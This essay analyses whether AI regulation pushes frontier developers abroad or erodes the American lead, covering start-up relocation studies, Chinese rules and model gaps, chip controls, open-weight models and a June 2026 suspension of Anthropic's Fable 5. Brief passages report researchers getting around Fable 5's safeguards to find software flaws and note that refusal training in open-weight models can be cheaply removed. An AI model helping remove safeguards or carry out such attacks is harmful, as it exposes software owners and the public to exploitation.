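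Founders and investors also have a political reason to talk about leaving the EU. In July 2025, weeks before the duties for general-purpose models began, dozens of them signed an open letter asking the EU to halt its enforcement plans and warning that the Act could force some companies to relocate, as BeBeez reported. They may have been sincere, but they could have given this warning without any plans to move.

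### How many leave, and what they take with them

*New evidence on startup relocation* (Domnick, Compano and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, found that 3.3 to 4.3 percent of European start-ups with venture capital had relocated. The rate among comparable start-ups without venture capital was 0.3 to 0.5 percent.

Of the venture-backed companies that moved, 97 percent kept some operations at home. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, reports that the study covered almost 17,000 venture-backed companies. That implies roughly 560 to 730 moves, of which about 20 were complete. In about a quarter of the moves, the chief executive stayed behind.

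Other counts differ widely, mostly because they cover different companies. Weik, Achleitner and Braun studied 11,000 venture-backed start-ups in 17 European countries, in research summarised by CEFS, their centre at the Technical University of Munich. Mind the Bridge's *Scaleup Migration?* covers only companies that had already grown considerably. Eurice's *EIC Impact Report 2026* gives a figure for companies supported by the European Innovation Council, an EU funding body.

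| Companies | Share that relocated | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Comparable start-ups without venture capital | 0.3–0.5% | Domnick and colleagues |
| Backed by the European Innovation Council | 1% | Eurice |
| Venture-backed start-ups | 3.3–4.3% | Domnick and colleagues |
| Venture-backed start-ups in 17 countries | 6% | CEFS |
| Larger, fast-growing companies | About 14% | Mind the Bridge |
| Founders in Atomico's survey | 15% | South Summit |

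More successful start-ups seem more likely to leave. Nearly 30 percent of European start-ups worth over $1 billion moved their headquarters between 2008 and 2021. In the Munich study, the 6 percent of start-ups that left accounted for 17 percent of the value that all the start-ups created, so the average company that left was about three times as valuable as the average one that stayed. Low relocation rates are therefore less reassuring than they look. However, moving may have made some of these companies valuable by giving them American customers and money.

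The 14 percent figure dates from 2017, four years before the Commission proposed the AI Act. More than four-fifths of those companies had moved to the United States. The later count of billion-dollar companies also ends in the year of the proposal. European companies were already leaving for the United States before the EU had an AI law, and none of these counts shows that the law made them leave faster.

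The Joint Research Centre's figures for individual countries support the same conclusion. Romania lost 14.9 percent of its venture-backed start-ups and Bulgaria 8.8 percent, but Italy and Spain lost only 1.9 percent. All four countries face the same AI Act, so the Act can't explain an eightfold difference between them. Small or less developed markets for customers and capital explain it better.

### Why they go to America

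Nearly three-quarters of the relocating companies in the Joint Research Centre's study went to the United States, most often to the areas around San Francisco, Boston and New York. Another 7 percent went to Britain. In research for the European Investment Bank's *Drivers of relocation by innovative EU startups and scaleups* (2026), the consulting firm EY asked founders and executives why companies relocate. The bank commissioned the research together with the European Commission.

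EY contacted 440 companies and interviewed 91. Twenty of those didn't fit the study, for example because non-Europeans had founded them outside Europe. This shows that company databases can be unreliable about where a start-up came from. The remaining 71 were not a representative sample.

The interviewees' main reasons for moving were access to customers and money. A company in the United States can sell to one large market in one language, while a company in the EU faces different national rules and habits. American investors also invest larger sums and take more risks. They often want the company to be legally American, usually through a parent company in Delaware, and in 11 cases they had explicitly asked for the move. The bank calls this preference the most significant immediate trigger.

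Start-ups usually satisfy such investors with a "flip", in which the founders create an American parent company to own the original European one. Sales staff and a founder or two may then move to the United States, while the engineers stay in Europe, where they are skilled and cheaper. Some of the American companies were little more than shell companies. All 71 companies had kept part of their business in Europe.

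Founders also complained about regulation, including labour law, monthly tax filings in Germany, compulsory visits to notaries and the GDPR. Many saw the AI Act as a barrier to experimentation, and some praised the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia for their flexible licensing. But 55 of the 71 companies were in the United States, 13 in Britain, and one each in Dubai, Singapore and New Zealand. If their main aim had been to escape strict rules, more than one should have chosen the Gulf.

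Regulation can also affect start-ups through their investors. The drop in American-led deals that Jin and colleagues linked to the GDPR shows that investors react to European law, and a fund that dislikes that law can refuse to invest unless the start-up has an American parent company. A founder who moved for this reason would truthfully cite funding, so the interviews probably understate the effect of regulation. However, investors also prefer Delaware for a reason unrelated to AI, which is that they know its company law.

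The relocation figures also leave out companies that founders living in the EU registered abroad from the start, since those companies never moved. The bank's study included some of these founders, who had registered abroad for the same reasons as founders who relocated their companies. If the AI Act led more founders to register new companies in Delaware, the number of new European companies would fall but the relocation rate wouldn't change. This could explain why start-ups declined while few companies moved, but nobody has yet counted enough of these founders to know whether it does.

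### From start-ups to frontier developers

A commentary in Fortune (2025) estimated that about ten companies in the world build models capable enough to fall under the AI Act's safety and security requirements. None of them is a small start-up. Most of the founders in these surveys were worried about the duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and medicine. If a start-up drops a product for screening job applicants because of the Act, that is weak evidence of how a company training a frontier model would respond.

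Start-ups are also easier to move. Domnick and colleagues found lower relocation rates among manufacturers than among companies with few physical assets, and Science|Business reports that rates were also lower for start-ups that need expensive equipment. Training frontier models requires very expensive equipment, although a developer may rent it.

In another respect, the start-up figures may understate Europe's risk of losing frontier developers. These developers need far more money than other start-ups, much of it from American investors, and American venture capital strongly predicts relocation. The companies that leave also tend to be more valuable. Europe has so few developers near the frontier that it could keep 96 percent of its start-ups and still lose the only one relevant to this argument.

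Moving a company's legal home abroad might change little about safety, however. If a Paris laboratory accepted billions of dollars from a Californian fund and made its French company a subsidiary of a Delaware one, official statistics might record a relocation, and Europe could lose tax revenue and some control over the company. But the Act would still apply to any models the laboratory sold in Europe.

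## Europe, China and the American lead

Europe has few developers near the frontier, and it had few before the Commission proposed the AI Act. In 2024 American organisations released 40 notable AI models, Chinese organisations 15 and European ones 3, according to figures reported in Scientific American. According to the policy journal American Affairs, Britain and France could still hope to compete several years ago, but only the United States and China can now bring together enough talent, data, energy and computing power.

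European spending on digital research and investment in AI start-ups were also far below American levels by 2021. *The Illusion of China's AI Prowess* (Toner, Xiao and Ding, 2023) lists the models that Chinese laboratories were trying to match at the time. OpenAI's GPT-3 appeared in 2020, and Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Chinchilla followed in 2022. All three came from American or British companies.

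It is harder to say when America's lead in computing power opened, because clusters of today's size hardly existed in 2021.

Mistral, Europe's best-known frontier developer, is some evidence against the view that the Act scared founders away. Three former Google DeepMind and Meta researchers founded it in Paris in April 2023, two years after the Act was proposed. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion at a valuation of €11.7 billion, mostly from ASML, a Dutch company that makes chip-making machines. Epoch AI's count of developers above the Act's computing threshold includes one European company, which is probably Mistral. One company can't show that the Act did no harm, because Europe might have had more companies like it without the Act.

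### What Draghi blamed

Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, gave the best-known account of Europe's lag in *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission that critics of the AI Act often quote. He counted around 100 EU laws focused on technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. He cited the Act's computing threshold as an example of rules that impose precautions in advance.

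But regulation is only one of the causes Draghi gives. Europe's capital markets are fragmented, its companies pay two to three times as much for electricity as American ones, and three American companies hold most of its cloud market. In a speech a year later, Draghi said the Act's first rules had taken effect without major complications. He wanted to pause the next stage, which covers high-risk systems and matters much less to frontier developers.

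A rough calculation shows how these causes compare. Suppose a European developer has €2 billion a year to spend, an American rival has €20 billion, and complying with the Act costs each of them €40 million a year, enough to employ 100 people at €400,000 each. That is 2 percent of the European budget and 0.2 percent of the American one. But repealing the Act would only raise the European developer's AI spending from €1.96 billion to €2 billion, and its rival would still have ten times as much.

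Energy might cost a European developer more than compliance does. If electricity is 5 percent of a training run's cost, paying two and a half times the American price adds 7.5 percent to the total. Developers can avoid that cost by training outside Europe. The EU AI Act's duties are harder to avoid, but they also bind American developers that sell in Europe, which limits how much of the gap between Europe and the United States the Act could explain.

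### What Chinese law requires

China has had binding AI rules for longer than Europe. Rules on AI-generated content came into force in January 2023 and, as Toner and colleagues note, oblige providers to "dispel rumors" spread with their products. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services followed in August 2023. They cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt developers that don't offer their models to the public there.

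Before release, a provider whose service could influence public opinion must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, China's internet regulator. In practice, the developer tests its own model, and officials then test it again. A technical standard from February 2024 lists 31 risks, including threats to the socialist system, discrimination and breaches of privacy. In sample tests, the model must give acceptable answers at least 90 percent of the time and refuse at least 95 percent of the questions on a forbidden list.

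China has since added to these rules:

- Since September 2025, providers have had to label AI-generated content, both visibly and in the file's hidden data.
- In December 2025 the regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, partly to prevent emotional dependence.
- In January 2026 an amendment to the Cybersecurity Law took effect that calls for more monitoring of AI risks, while also promising state support for AI research and computing.

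Most of China's AI regulation still concerns the content that models produce for the public. Official Chinese guidance also discusses biological weapons and loss of control, but it is voluntary.

### Whether China disproves the claim

Since 2021, Chinese regulators have held back chatbots until they passed political tests, though Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, claimed that year that "China is not busy stopping things because of regulation". Chinese developers have still moved much closer to the frontier, which suggests that binding rules don't always drive frontier development away.

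Investors don't seem to have avoided Chinese developers either. Z.ai, the Beijing developer of the GLM models, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion and was worth about $65 billion by July, according to CAISI (2026), the US government's AI testing centre. Its revenue in 2025 was only $105 million, but had doubled every year since 2022.

Toner and colleagues reported in 2023 that many Chinese start-ups were basing themselves overseas, partly to escape strict regulation at home. They also wanted foreign investors and hoped to avoid American restrictions on Chinese companies, so it isn't clear how many would have left because of the rules alone. As in Europe, the companies that left were start-ups, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, stayed in China.

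Defenders of the displacement argument can reply that content rules burden developers less than rules on catastrophic risk. The exemption in the 2023 measures supports this reply. A developer can train its next model while officials question its finished chatbot about politics. A law that required proof of safety before each large training run would stop training until the developer provided that proof.

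Content rules can still make a product worse. One Chinese chief executive joked to Xiao that Chinese models weren't allowed to count to ten, because eight and nine might suggest 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square protests. Toner and colleagues expected such restrictions to be a serious obstacle. When they wrote, a draft of the 2023 measures would have required developers to verify the truth of their training data, but the final version only required them to take effective steps to improve it.

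That change may be the most useful part of the Chinese example. Carnegie Endowment (2026) attributes China's continued innovation partly to its style of governing AI, which officials describe as small, fast and nimble. A government that revises an unworkable duty within months will do less damage than one that leaves it in place for years. China's experience therefore refutes the claim that any binding rule pushes developers away from the frontier, but China hasn't tested a strict rule on training.

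### How far behind Chinese models are

A rule that slows American developers matters more if Chinese developers are close behind. In 2023, Chinese researchers told Toner and colleagues that China's language models were at least two or three years behind American ones. Recent estimates of the gap are much lower, but they vary from weeks to most of a year.

CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro and compared the results with DeepSeek's own. Epoch AI has tracked the best American and Chinese models since 2023. Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.* reports an assessment of Kimi K3 by Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) give the gap as a percentage of performance.

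| Estimate | Period | How far China trails |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, best models of each country | Since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| CAISI, DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own choice of tests, same model | April 2026 | About 2 months |
| Fedasiuk, Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Weeks |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in ChinaTechNews | June 2026 | 6 percent |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3 percent |

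Percentage scores are the least informative measure of the American lead, because an average over easy tests will show a small gap however far apart the models are on hard ones. On one mathematics test in CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek's model scored 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100. On a private test of translating software from one programming language to another, DeepSeek's model scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

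CAISI's method is meant to allow for this. It estimates each model's ability and each task's difficulty together. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 on the resulting scale and DeepSeek's model scored 800. Each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's 460-point lead multiplies them by about 13. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

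Developers can also improve their results by choosing favourable tests or training towards public ones, which may be why DeepSeek's figures look so much better. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the American chip controls, so it isn't disinterested. But it chose its tests before it saw the results, and some of the tests were private.

Kimi K3, released in July 2026, made the gap look much smaller. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model ranked above Claude Opus 4.8 in a popular comparison of text answers. Opus 4.8 had been Anthropic's flagship until June. Estimates of the gap may disagree partly because they count from different dates. A model that matches Opus 4.8 in July is only weeks behind counting from when Anthropic replaced Opus 4.8, but further behind counting from when Anthropic released it.

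Kimi K3 did much worse at hacking, one of the skills that worries governments most. UK AISI / CAISI (2026), a joint assessment by the British and American testing bodies, tested models on a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached 28.5. In 41 tests based on real software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, whereas the best models did so in 20 on average.

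These results were preliminary, and Kimi K3 completed the entire network attack once in ten attempts. Even so, a lead in dangerous capabilities can be longer than the lead in ordinary chat. The Decoder reports that the British institute earlier estimated the gap for open-weight models at four to seven months, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025.

### What compliance costs in time

Spending money on compliance delays a developer very little. Suppose compliance takes 2 percent of a training budget, as in the European example, and developers' training computation quadruples every year. With 2 percent less computation, a developer would be about five days behind where it would otherwise have been. A cost of 10 percent would delay it by about four weeks.

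Mandatory waiting shortens a lead more, and how much more depends largely on whether the delay repeats. Suppose again that the American developer is eight months ahead and has to spend three months on tests. If it can train its next model during the tests, its lead settles at five months. If it can't start training until the tests are over, it loses three months with each generation, and its rival overtakes it in the third.

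A safety rule may also save time by preventing accidents. Parrack (2026) points out in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A rule that prevented some of these setbacks would slow a developer less than its paperwork suggests, although nobody knows how many it would have prevented.

### Chip controls as a brake on China

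The United States can also protect its lead by slowing its rivals. Parrack estimates that America has nine times as much AI computing power as China, and that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. If computation quadruples every year, the gap between developers puts the Chinese one about 11 months behind, compared with a delay of five days from the cost of compliance.

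Chinese models are mostly less than 11 months behind American ones, so their developers must be making up some of the difference in other ways. Bloomberg Intelligence describes their approach as leaner. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, reports that American agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts don't think this fully explains why the gap is so small.

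Chip controls don't explain the whole computing gap, because American companies also have far more capital. But Chinese developers have depended heavily on American hardware. Toner and colleagues found 17 Chinese language models trained on chips from the American company Nvidia and only three trained on Chinese chips. In 2023 Chinese companies could also legally rent American chips through cloud services.

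In November 2026, the American government restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. A new rule requires licences for such chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Unnamed sources cited by The Business Times (2026) in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* say Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

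Moonshot has a stake in how people see the rule, and it may keep some of its access. But if the estimate is even half right, the restriction would set Moonshot back about three months with every major release, as much as the strict American testing rule in the example would set back an American developer.

Parrack uses this advantage to argue that the United States has room to slow down. Having 3.5 times the computing power makes research only about 1.9 times as fast, because experiments don't all run usefully in parallel. This fits a rule of thumb that research speed grows with the square root of computing power. Under that rule, an American developer would need just 29 percent of its chips to match a Chinese rival's speed. It could use 57 percent for research and still be about 1.4 times as fast, leaving the rest for safety, security and serving customers.

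This depends on the advantage lasting and on the right company having it. Parrack considers what would happen if export controls failed, or if China pooled its computing power and the United States couldn't. If America's nine units were split equally among five developers, each would have 1.8 units to a Chinese project's one, which is still a lead but a much smaller one. Computing power also doesn't stop a rival from erasing the lead by stealing a copy of the finished model, so Parrack wants developers to use the extra time to improve their security.

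### Anthropic's six-week delay

In November 2026 the frontier developer Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, although no law required it to. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights from theft. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced the delay in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) and said that no incident had prompted it.

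Amodei called six weeks a very substantial delay, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. An American rival that was two months behind Anthropic could be about two weeks behind by January. Amodei also said American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12 to 23 percent of that lead.

The effect on the whole field is much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) calculated for the forecasting group AI Futures Project that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. Anthropic continued its other research during the delay, so it could keep improving its methods before using them in a large training run.

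Both estimates can be right, because a company can lose much of its advantage while the world's progress barely changes. A law that bound only one developer would have the same effect. A law that covered every American developer would leave their ranking much the same and slow the world's progress more, but all of them would lose ground to Chinese developers.

Lifland also modelled a waiting period before a company may use a new model to help develop more capable ones. Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. If that wait applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei suggests a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days, which Lifland expects would delay the same milestones by about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. A short wait repeated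 for every model can therefore slow progress more than a long one-time wait.

Some readers doubted that Anthropic had given up much. One commenter on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), StanislavKrym's post on the forum LessWrong, asked whether the company had simply finished a round of pretraining and would use its chips for the next stage anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose such a trick.

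The episode is a limited test of binding rules. Anthropic chose the timing and could have resumed early if a rival had surged ahead. A developer under a legal duty couldn't, so the law might set it back more, or less if its American competitors had to wait too.

### What the loss-of-lead argument depends on

*Cruxes on US lead for some domestic AI regulation* (Stein-Perlman, 2023) sets out the questions that determine how much American rules would reduce the country's lead in AI, and how much that would matter. The argument that regulation erodes the lead applies only to rules that slow the development of dangerous systems. Incident reporting hardly slows anyone, and limits on publishing research or sharing model weights could slow foreign developers more than American ones.

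| Question | Stein-Perlman in 2023 | Since then |
|---|---|---|
| Do leading developers already do what the rule requires? | If so, it costs little speed but adds little safety | American state laws have stayed close to existing practice |
| Would China follow American rules? | Very unlikely | China has kept its own, mostly on content |
| Does American work speed up Chinese work? | Left open | American agencies accuse six Chinese companies of training on American models |
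| Could China still get chips? | Left open | Licences now cover some overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies |
| Could an American developer move abroad? | Left open | Export controls and sanctions law would make it hard |
| Would the government drop the rule if the lead shrank? | Left open | No American test yet, but the EU has postponed its high-risk duties |

Stein-Perlman thought the government should avoid slowing leading developers much. He said he might change his mind if foreign developers turned out to be further behind than he believed, or American ones less safe by comparison. Chinese developers have since come closer, which by his reasoning makes slowing down harder to justify. His argument therefore depends more than it did in 2023 on his impression that leading American developers were "a lot" safer than Chinese ones.

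Toner and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion the same year, that fear of China shouldn't stop the United States from regulating. Sam Altman had just told the Senate that regulation could slow American industry so that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". They replied that China was years behind, relied on American research and had stricter rules of its own. China is no longer years behind, and its rules turned out to be less of an obstacle than they expected, but their point about its reliance on American research has held up better.

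They compared Chinese developers to a cyclist riding in the leaders' slipstream, who slows down when the leaders do. Suppose American developers stop for three months when their Chinese rivals are eight months behind. If the rivals' progress is entirely their own, the gap shrinks to five months. If half of it comes from American models and research, and that half stops too, the gap shrinks only to 6.5 months.

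The benefit of following the leader may not disappear immediately, because a rival can go on learning from models that are already public. But the example shows why the present gap is a poor guide to how a rule would affect the American lead. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, make the same point and separate the capabilities China develops itself from those it gets through smuggled chips, espionage or training on American models' answers. They think the last of these deserves particular attention, because it may matter a great deal and developers can act on it.

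How much lead the United States needs depends on how long safety work takes. Amodei rejects a pause, partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, but he thinks developers can make the risks very small if they slow down and make the right choices. Lifland thinks making the risks that small would take many years, far longer than any estimate of the American lead, and so would probably require an agreement with China. He would pause now and try to negotiate one. If China refused, he would have American developers resume as slowly as they could without losing to it.

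## Open-weight models as a replacement for regulated ones

Many customers need only a model that is good enough for their work. If a safety rule delays a closed model (one that people can use only through services its developer controls), raises its price or removes it from the market, these customers may be able to run a downloadable model instead.

Customers can run an open-weight model on their own chips or rent it from a hosting company. The hosting company can watch for misuse and close an account, but the customer can then take the same model elsewhere. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, says that a developer that releases its weights permanently loses the ability to monitor every user, ban people or withdraw the model. Users can also often undo the training that makes a model refuse dangerous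 requests. Switching to an open-weight model could therefore do more harm than switching between two closed services, even if the open-weight developer was as careful before release as the closed ones.

A small price rise would probably not cause many customers to switch, because open models are already much cheaper. On tasks that both models solved every time, AISI put the cost at $15.17 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with Z.ai's GLM-5.2. If a rule raised the cost of using Opus 4.6 by 5 percent, it would go from 2.5 to 2.6 times the cost of using GLM-5.2. Delays and withdrawals matter more, because they can stop a customer from doing something at all.

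### Which duties the AI Act waives

The AI Act exempts free and open-source models from only some of its duties. The table follows the European Commission's *Article 53* and its *General FAQ*.

| Duty | Closed model | Free and open model | Either kind, with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
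| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, adversarial testing, incident reports and cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

To qualify, a developer must publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model. The licence must let anyone use, change and redistribute the model without payment. Epoch AI lists Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as an open-weight model with restricted use, so it may not qualify. The later Kimi K2.5 has no such restrictions.

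The waived duties are about transparency, which open release already partly provides. But publishing a model's weights doesn't necessarily reveal what the developer trained it on or whether it respected copyright. *Recital 104*, an explanatory note in the Act, gives this as the reason for keeping the other two duties. It also states that openness is not a sufficient reason to exempt the developer of a model that poses systemic risk. This makes sense because people can still use a model for cyberattacks even if others can inspect it.

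The strongest open and closed models should therefore face the same duties, but the Act's computing threshold can separate models of similar ability. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, a little over half the threshold of 10^25. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released five months earlier, is 6.6 × 10^25. Kimi K2.5 scored 148 on Epoch's capabilities index and GPT-5 scored 150, a difference within the margin of error. The Act presumes that GPT-5 poses systemic risk but does not presume this of Kimi K2.5, which is free.

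The figure for GPT-5 is speculative, but GPT-5 would fall below the threshold only if the figure were more than six times too high. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold. Epoch's estimates predate GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3, which may have taken more computation.

American policy may have a similar gap. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary reviews of frontier models for cyber risk don't yet cover open ones.

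### Who answers for a modified model

According to the European Commission, someone who modifies a general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. For Kimi K2.5, that threshold would be about 1.9 × 10^24 operations. If the modifier can't find out the original's figure, Mondaq's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General Purpose AI Models* gives the threshold as a third of 10^25 operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for others.

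The Commission set a high computation limit so that ordinary companies could adapt models without taking on the paperwork for the whole model. But removing a model's refusals also takes far less computation than the limit. A person who does this and publishes the result will usually have no duties as a model provider, although other laws may cover what people do with it. The original developer is still responsible for the version it released but cannot control the copies. The Commission could order the developer to stop offering the model in Europe but could not retrieve copies people had already downloaded.

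### Whether the exemption encourages open release

A developer has little reason to publish its weights just to get the exemption. Suppose the waived paperwork would cost €2 million a year, and selling access to a closed model would earn €100 million. Publishing the weights would save the €2 million but let other companies sell access to the same model. The exemption could matter more to a university or small start-up that earns almost nothing from its model, though it does not cover models with systemic risk.

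*Open Source and AI*, by the French consultancy inno3, similarly calls the Act's exclusion of free and open AI systems "largely formal", because the duties on copyright and training data remain. The exclusion covers finished products rather than models. It also doesn't apply to high-risk or prohibited uses, according to Linux Foundation Europe's *What Open Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act* (2025). Kazeeva, a researcher in Austria, objects that the Act doesn't define these open-source systems precisely. A vague definition might tempt companies to call partly open products open, but that would change how they label their products more than the products themselves.

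The timing also suggests that developers had other reasons. Lambert and Brand (2026) found in *The ATOM Report* that Chinese open models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025, days before the Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The models behind that rise were released between September 2024 and April 2025. Their developers could have known about the exemption in advance, but they sold little in Europe and had little to gain from it.

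### What downloads and traffic show

Every measure of usage puts Chinese open models ahead of American ones, but the size of the lead depends on what researchers count. The figures come from Lambert and Brand, The Decoder's *China wins the open model race*, and *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on a personal website. Two rows use data from OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to models from many developers and measures traffic in tokens, the short pieces of text that models process.

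| Measure | Period | Chinese share | American share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloads of about 1,500 open language models (Lambert and Brand) | To March 2026 | 56% | 35% |
| Downloads of popular new open models of all kinds (The Decoder) | 2025 | 44% | 28% |
| New adaptations of open language models (Lambert and Brand) | February 2026 | 70% | Not given |
| OpenRouter traffic to leading open models (Lambert and Brand) | January 2026 | 73% | Not given |
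| OpenRouter traffic to all models (*Quantitative Analysis*) | Late June 2026 | At least 66% | At least 29% |

Downloads are a poor measure of use. A bank that downloads a model once and runs it for 10,000 employees adds one download to the count, while a program that fetches a small model every night for testing adds 365 a year. Hugging Face (2026), the website that most of these downloads come from, also reports that models with no clear country account for about half of them. It puts the Chinese share over the past year at 41 percent. The two figures probably have different bases, because otherwise only about 9 percent would be left for the United States and everyone else.

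Most downloads are also of models too small to replace a frontier model. About three-quarters are of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while Moonshot's Kimi K2 models have about a trillion. In February 2026, people downloaded six small models from Alibaba's Qwen family as often as everything from six other organisations, including OpenAI, Moonshot and Z.ai. Among large models, Lambert and Brand found that America's GPT-OSS 120B and Nemotron 3 Super were downloaded far more than is typical for models their size, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 were downloaded less than is typical.

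Traffic reflects actual use more closely, but OpenRouter's customers aren't typical. They chose a service that makes switching easy, and OpenAI's models receive less than 5 percent of its traffic, far below the company's share of the wider market. Lambert and Brand's traffic data also cover only the ten most popular open models each month.

Most of these figures compare open models only with one another, so they can't show whether customers are leaving closed ones. Meta's share of OpenRouter's open-model traffic fell from 37 percent in January 2025 to zero a year later as DeepSeek and Xiaomi grew, but this was a shift between developers of open-weight models.

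### Why people choose open models

Download and traffic counts don't show why people choose open models. AISI lists several advantages of these models: customers can keep their data private, adapt the model to a task and pay only for computing power, and no provider can change or retire the model. AISI doesn't mention avoiding safety rules, though customers who wanted to avoid them might not admit it.

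Open models have also become good enough for more kinds of paid work. In August 2026, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's rapid revenue growth. Developers quoted in *Quantitative Analysis* disagreed about the earlier GLM-5.2. One built two programs with it over a weekend for $20 and noticed nothing wrong, while another complained that its reasoning went in circles. GLM-5.2 also used about 42,000 tokens on a task, compared with 16,000 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so it saved less money than its price per token suggested.

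Customers can switch quickly when a new model is good and cheap, even without pressure from regulation. According to figures from the research organisation RAND, cited in the same post, Chinese models' share of the world market rose from 3 to 13 percent within two months of DeepSeek releasing R1 in January 2025. Neither the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models nor California's SB 53 applied at the time. Researchers studying a safety rule could easily mistake a switch like this for an effect of the rule.

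Regulation is most likely to influence customers by affecting whether models stay available. A company that has lost access to a model overnight, as customers of one frontier developer did in June 2026, may want one that nobody can switch off, whether or not it objects to safety rules.

### Eighteen days without Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners. On the evening of 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered it to cut off foreigners' access. The order was the first export control on particular AI models, according to *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026). Anthropic couldn't check nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans.

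The government had learned that Amazon researchers had got around Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the order prevented very little, because weaker models, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also shown how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this conclusion, but if it is right, anyone willing to use another model still had access to those abilities after Fable 5 was withdrawn.

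*Quantitative Analysis* tracked OpenRouter's traffic during June and provides the best available data on where customers went. The Chinese row in the table is the combined share of DeepSeek, MiniMax, Tencent, Xiaomi and Z.ai.

| | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 16–22 June | 23–29 June |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total traffic (trillion tokens) | 24 | 29 | 32 | 32 |
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.7% | 17.6% |
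| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.7% | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Five Chinese developers | 66.8% | 67.6% | 67.2% | 65.8% |

The post overstates Z.ai's growth when it concludes that Z.ai took most of the share Anthropic lost. It counts Z.ai as rising from zero to 6.7 percent in two weeks, but its own daily figures show Z.ai's older model, GLM-5.1, handling about 63 billion tokens a day in early June, nearly 2 percent of the traffic. The five Chinese developers' combined share also fell slightly, which suggests that Z.ai gained largely at the expense of other Chinese companies. But developers missing from the table gained nearly 5 percentage points, and some of them may be Chinese too.

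Z.ai's growth probably came more from its new model than from the order. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, GLM-5.1 handled 50 billion tokens, fewer than usual. Traffic to Z.ai's models rose to 262 billion tokens on Tuesday, when the company announced GLM-5.2, and to 600 billion on Wednesday, when it released the weights. Some of the new customers may have been former Fable 5 users, but a cheap and capable new model would have attracted traffic anyway.

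Anthropic didn't lose much traffic on OpenRouter either. Its traffic fell by about 5 percent between the second and fourth weeks of June, but was still more than a fifth higher than in the week before Fable 5 came out. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said all its other models remained available, so customers could go back to the one they had been using days earlier. Fable 5 had been on the market for only three days, too short for most companies to build anything important on it.

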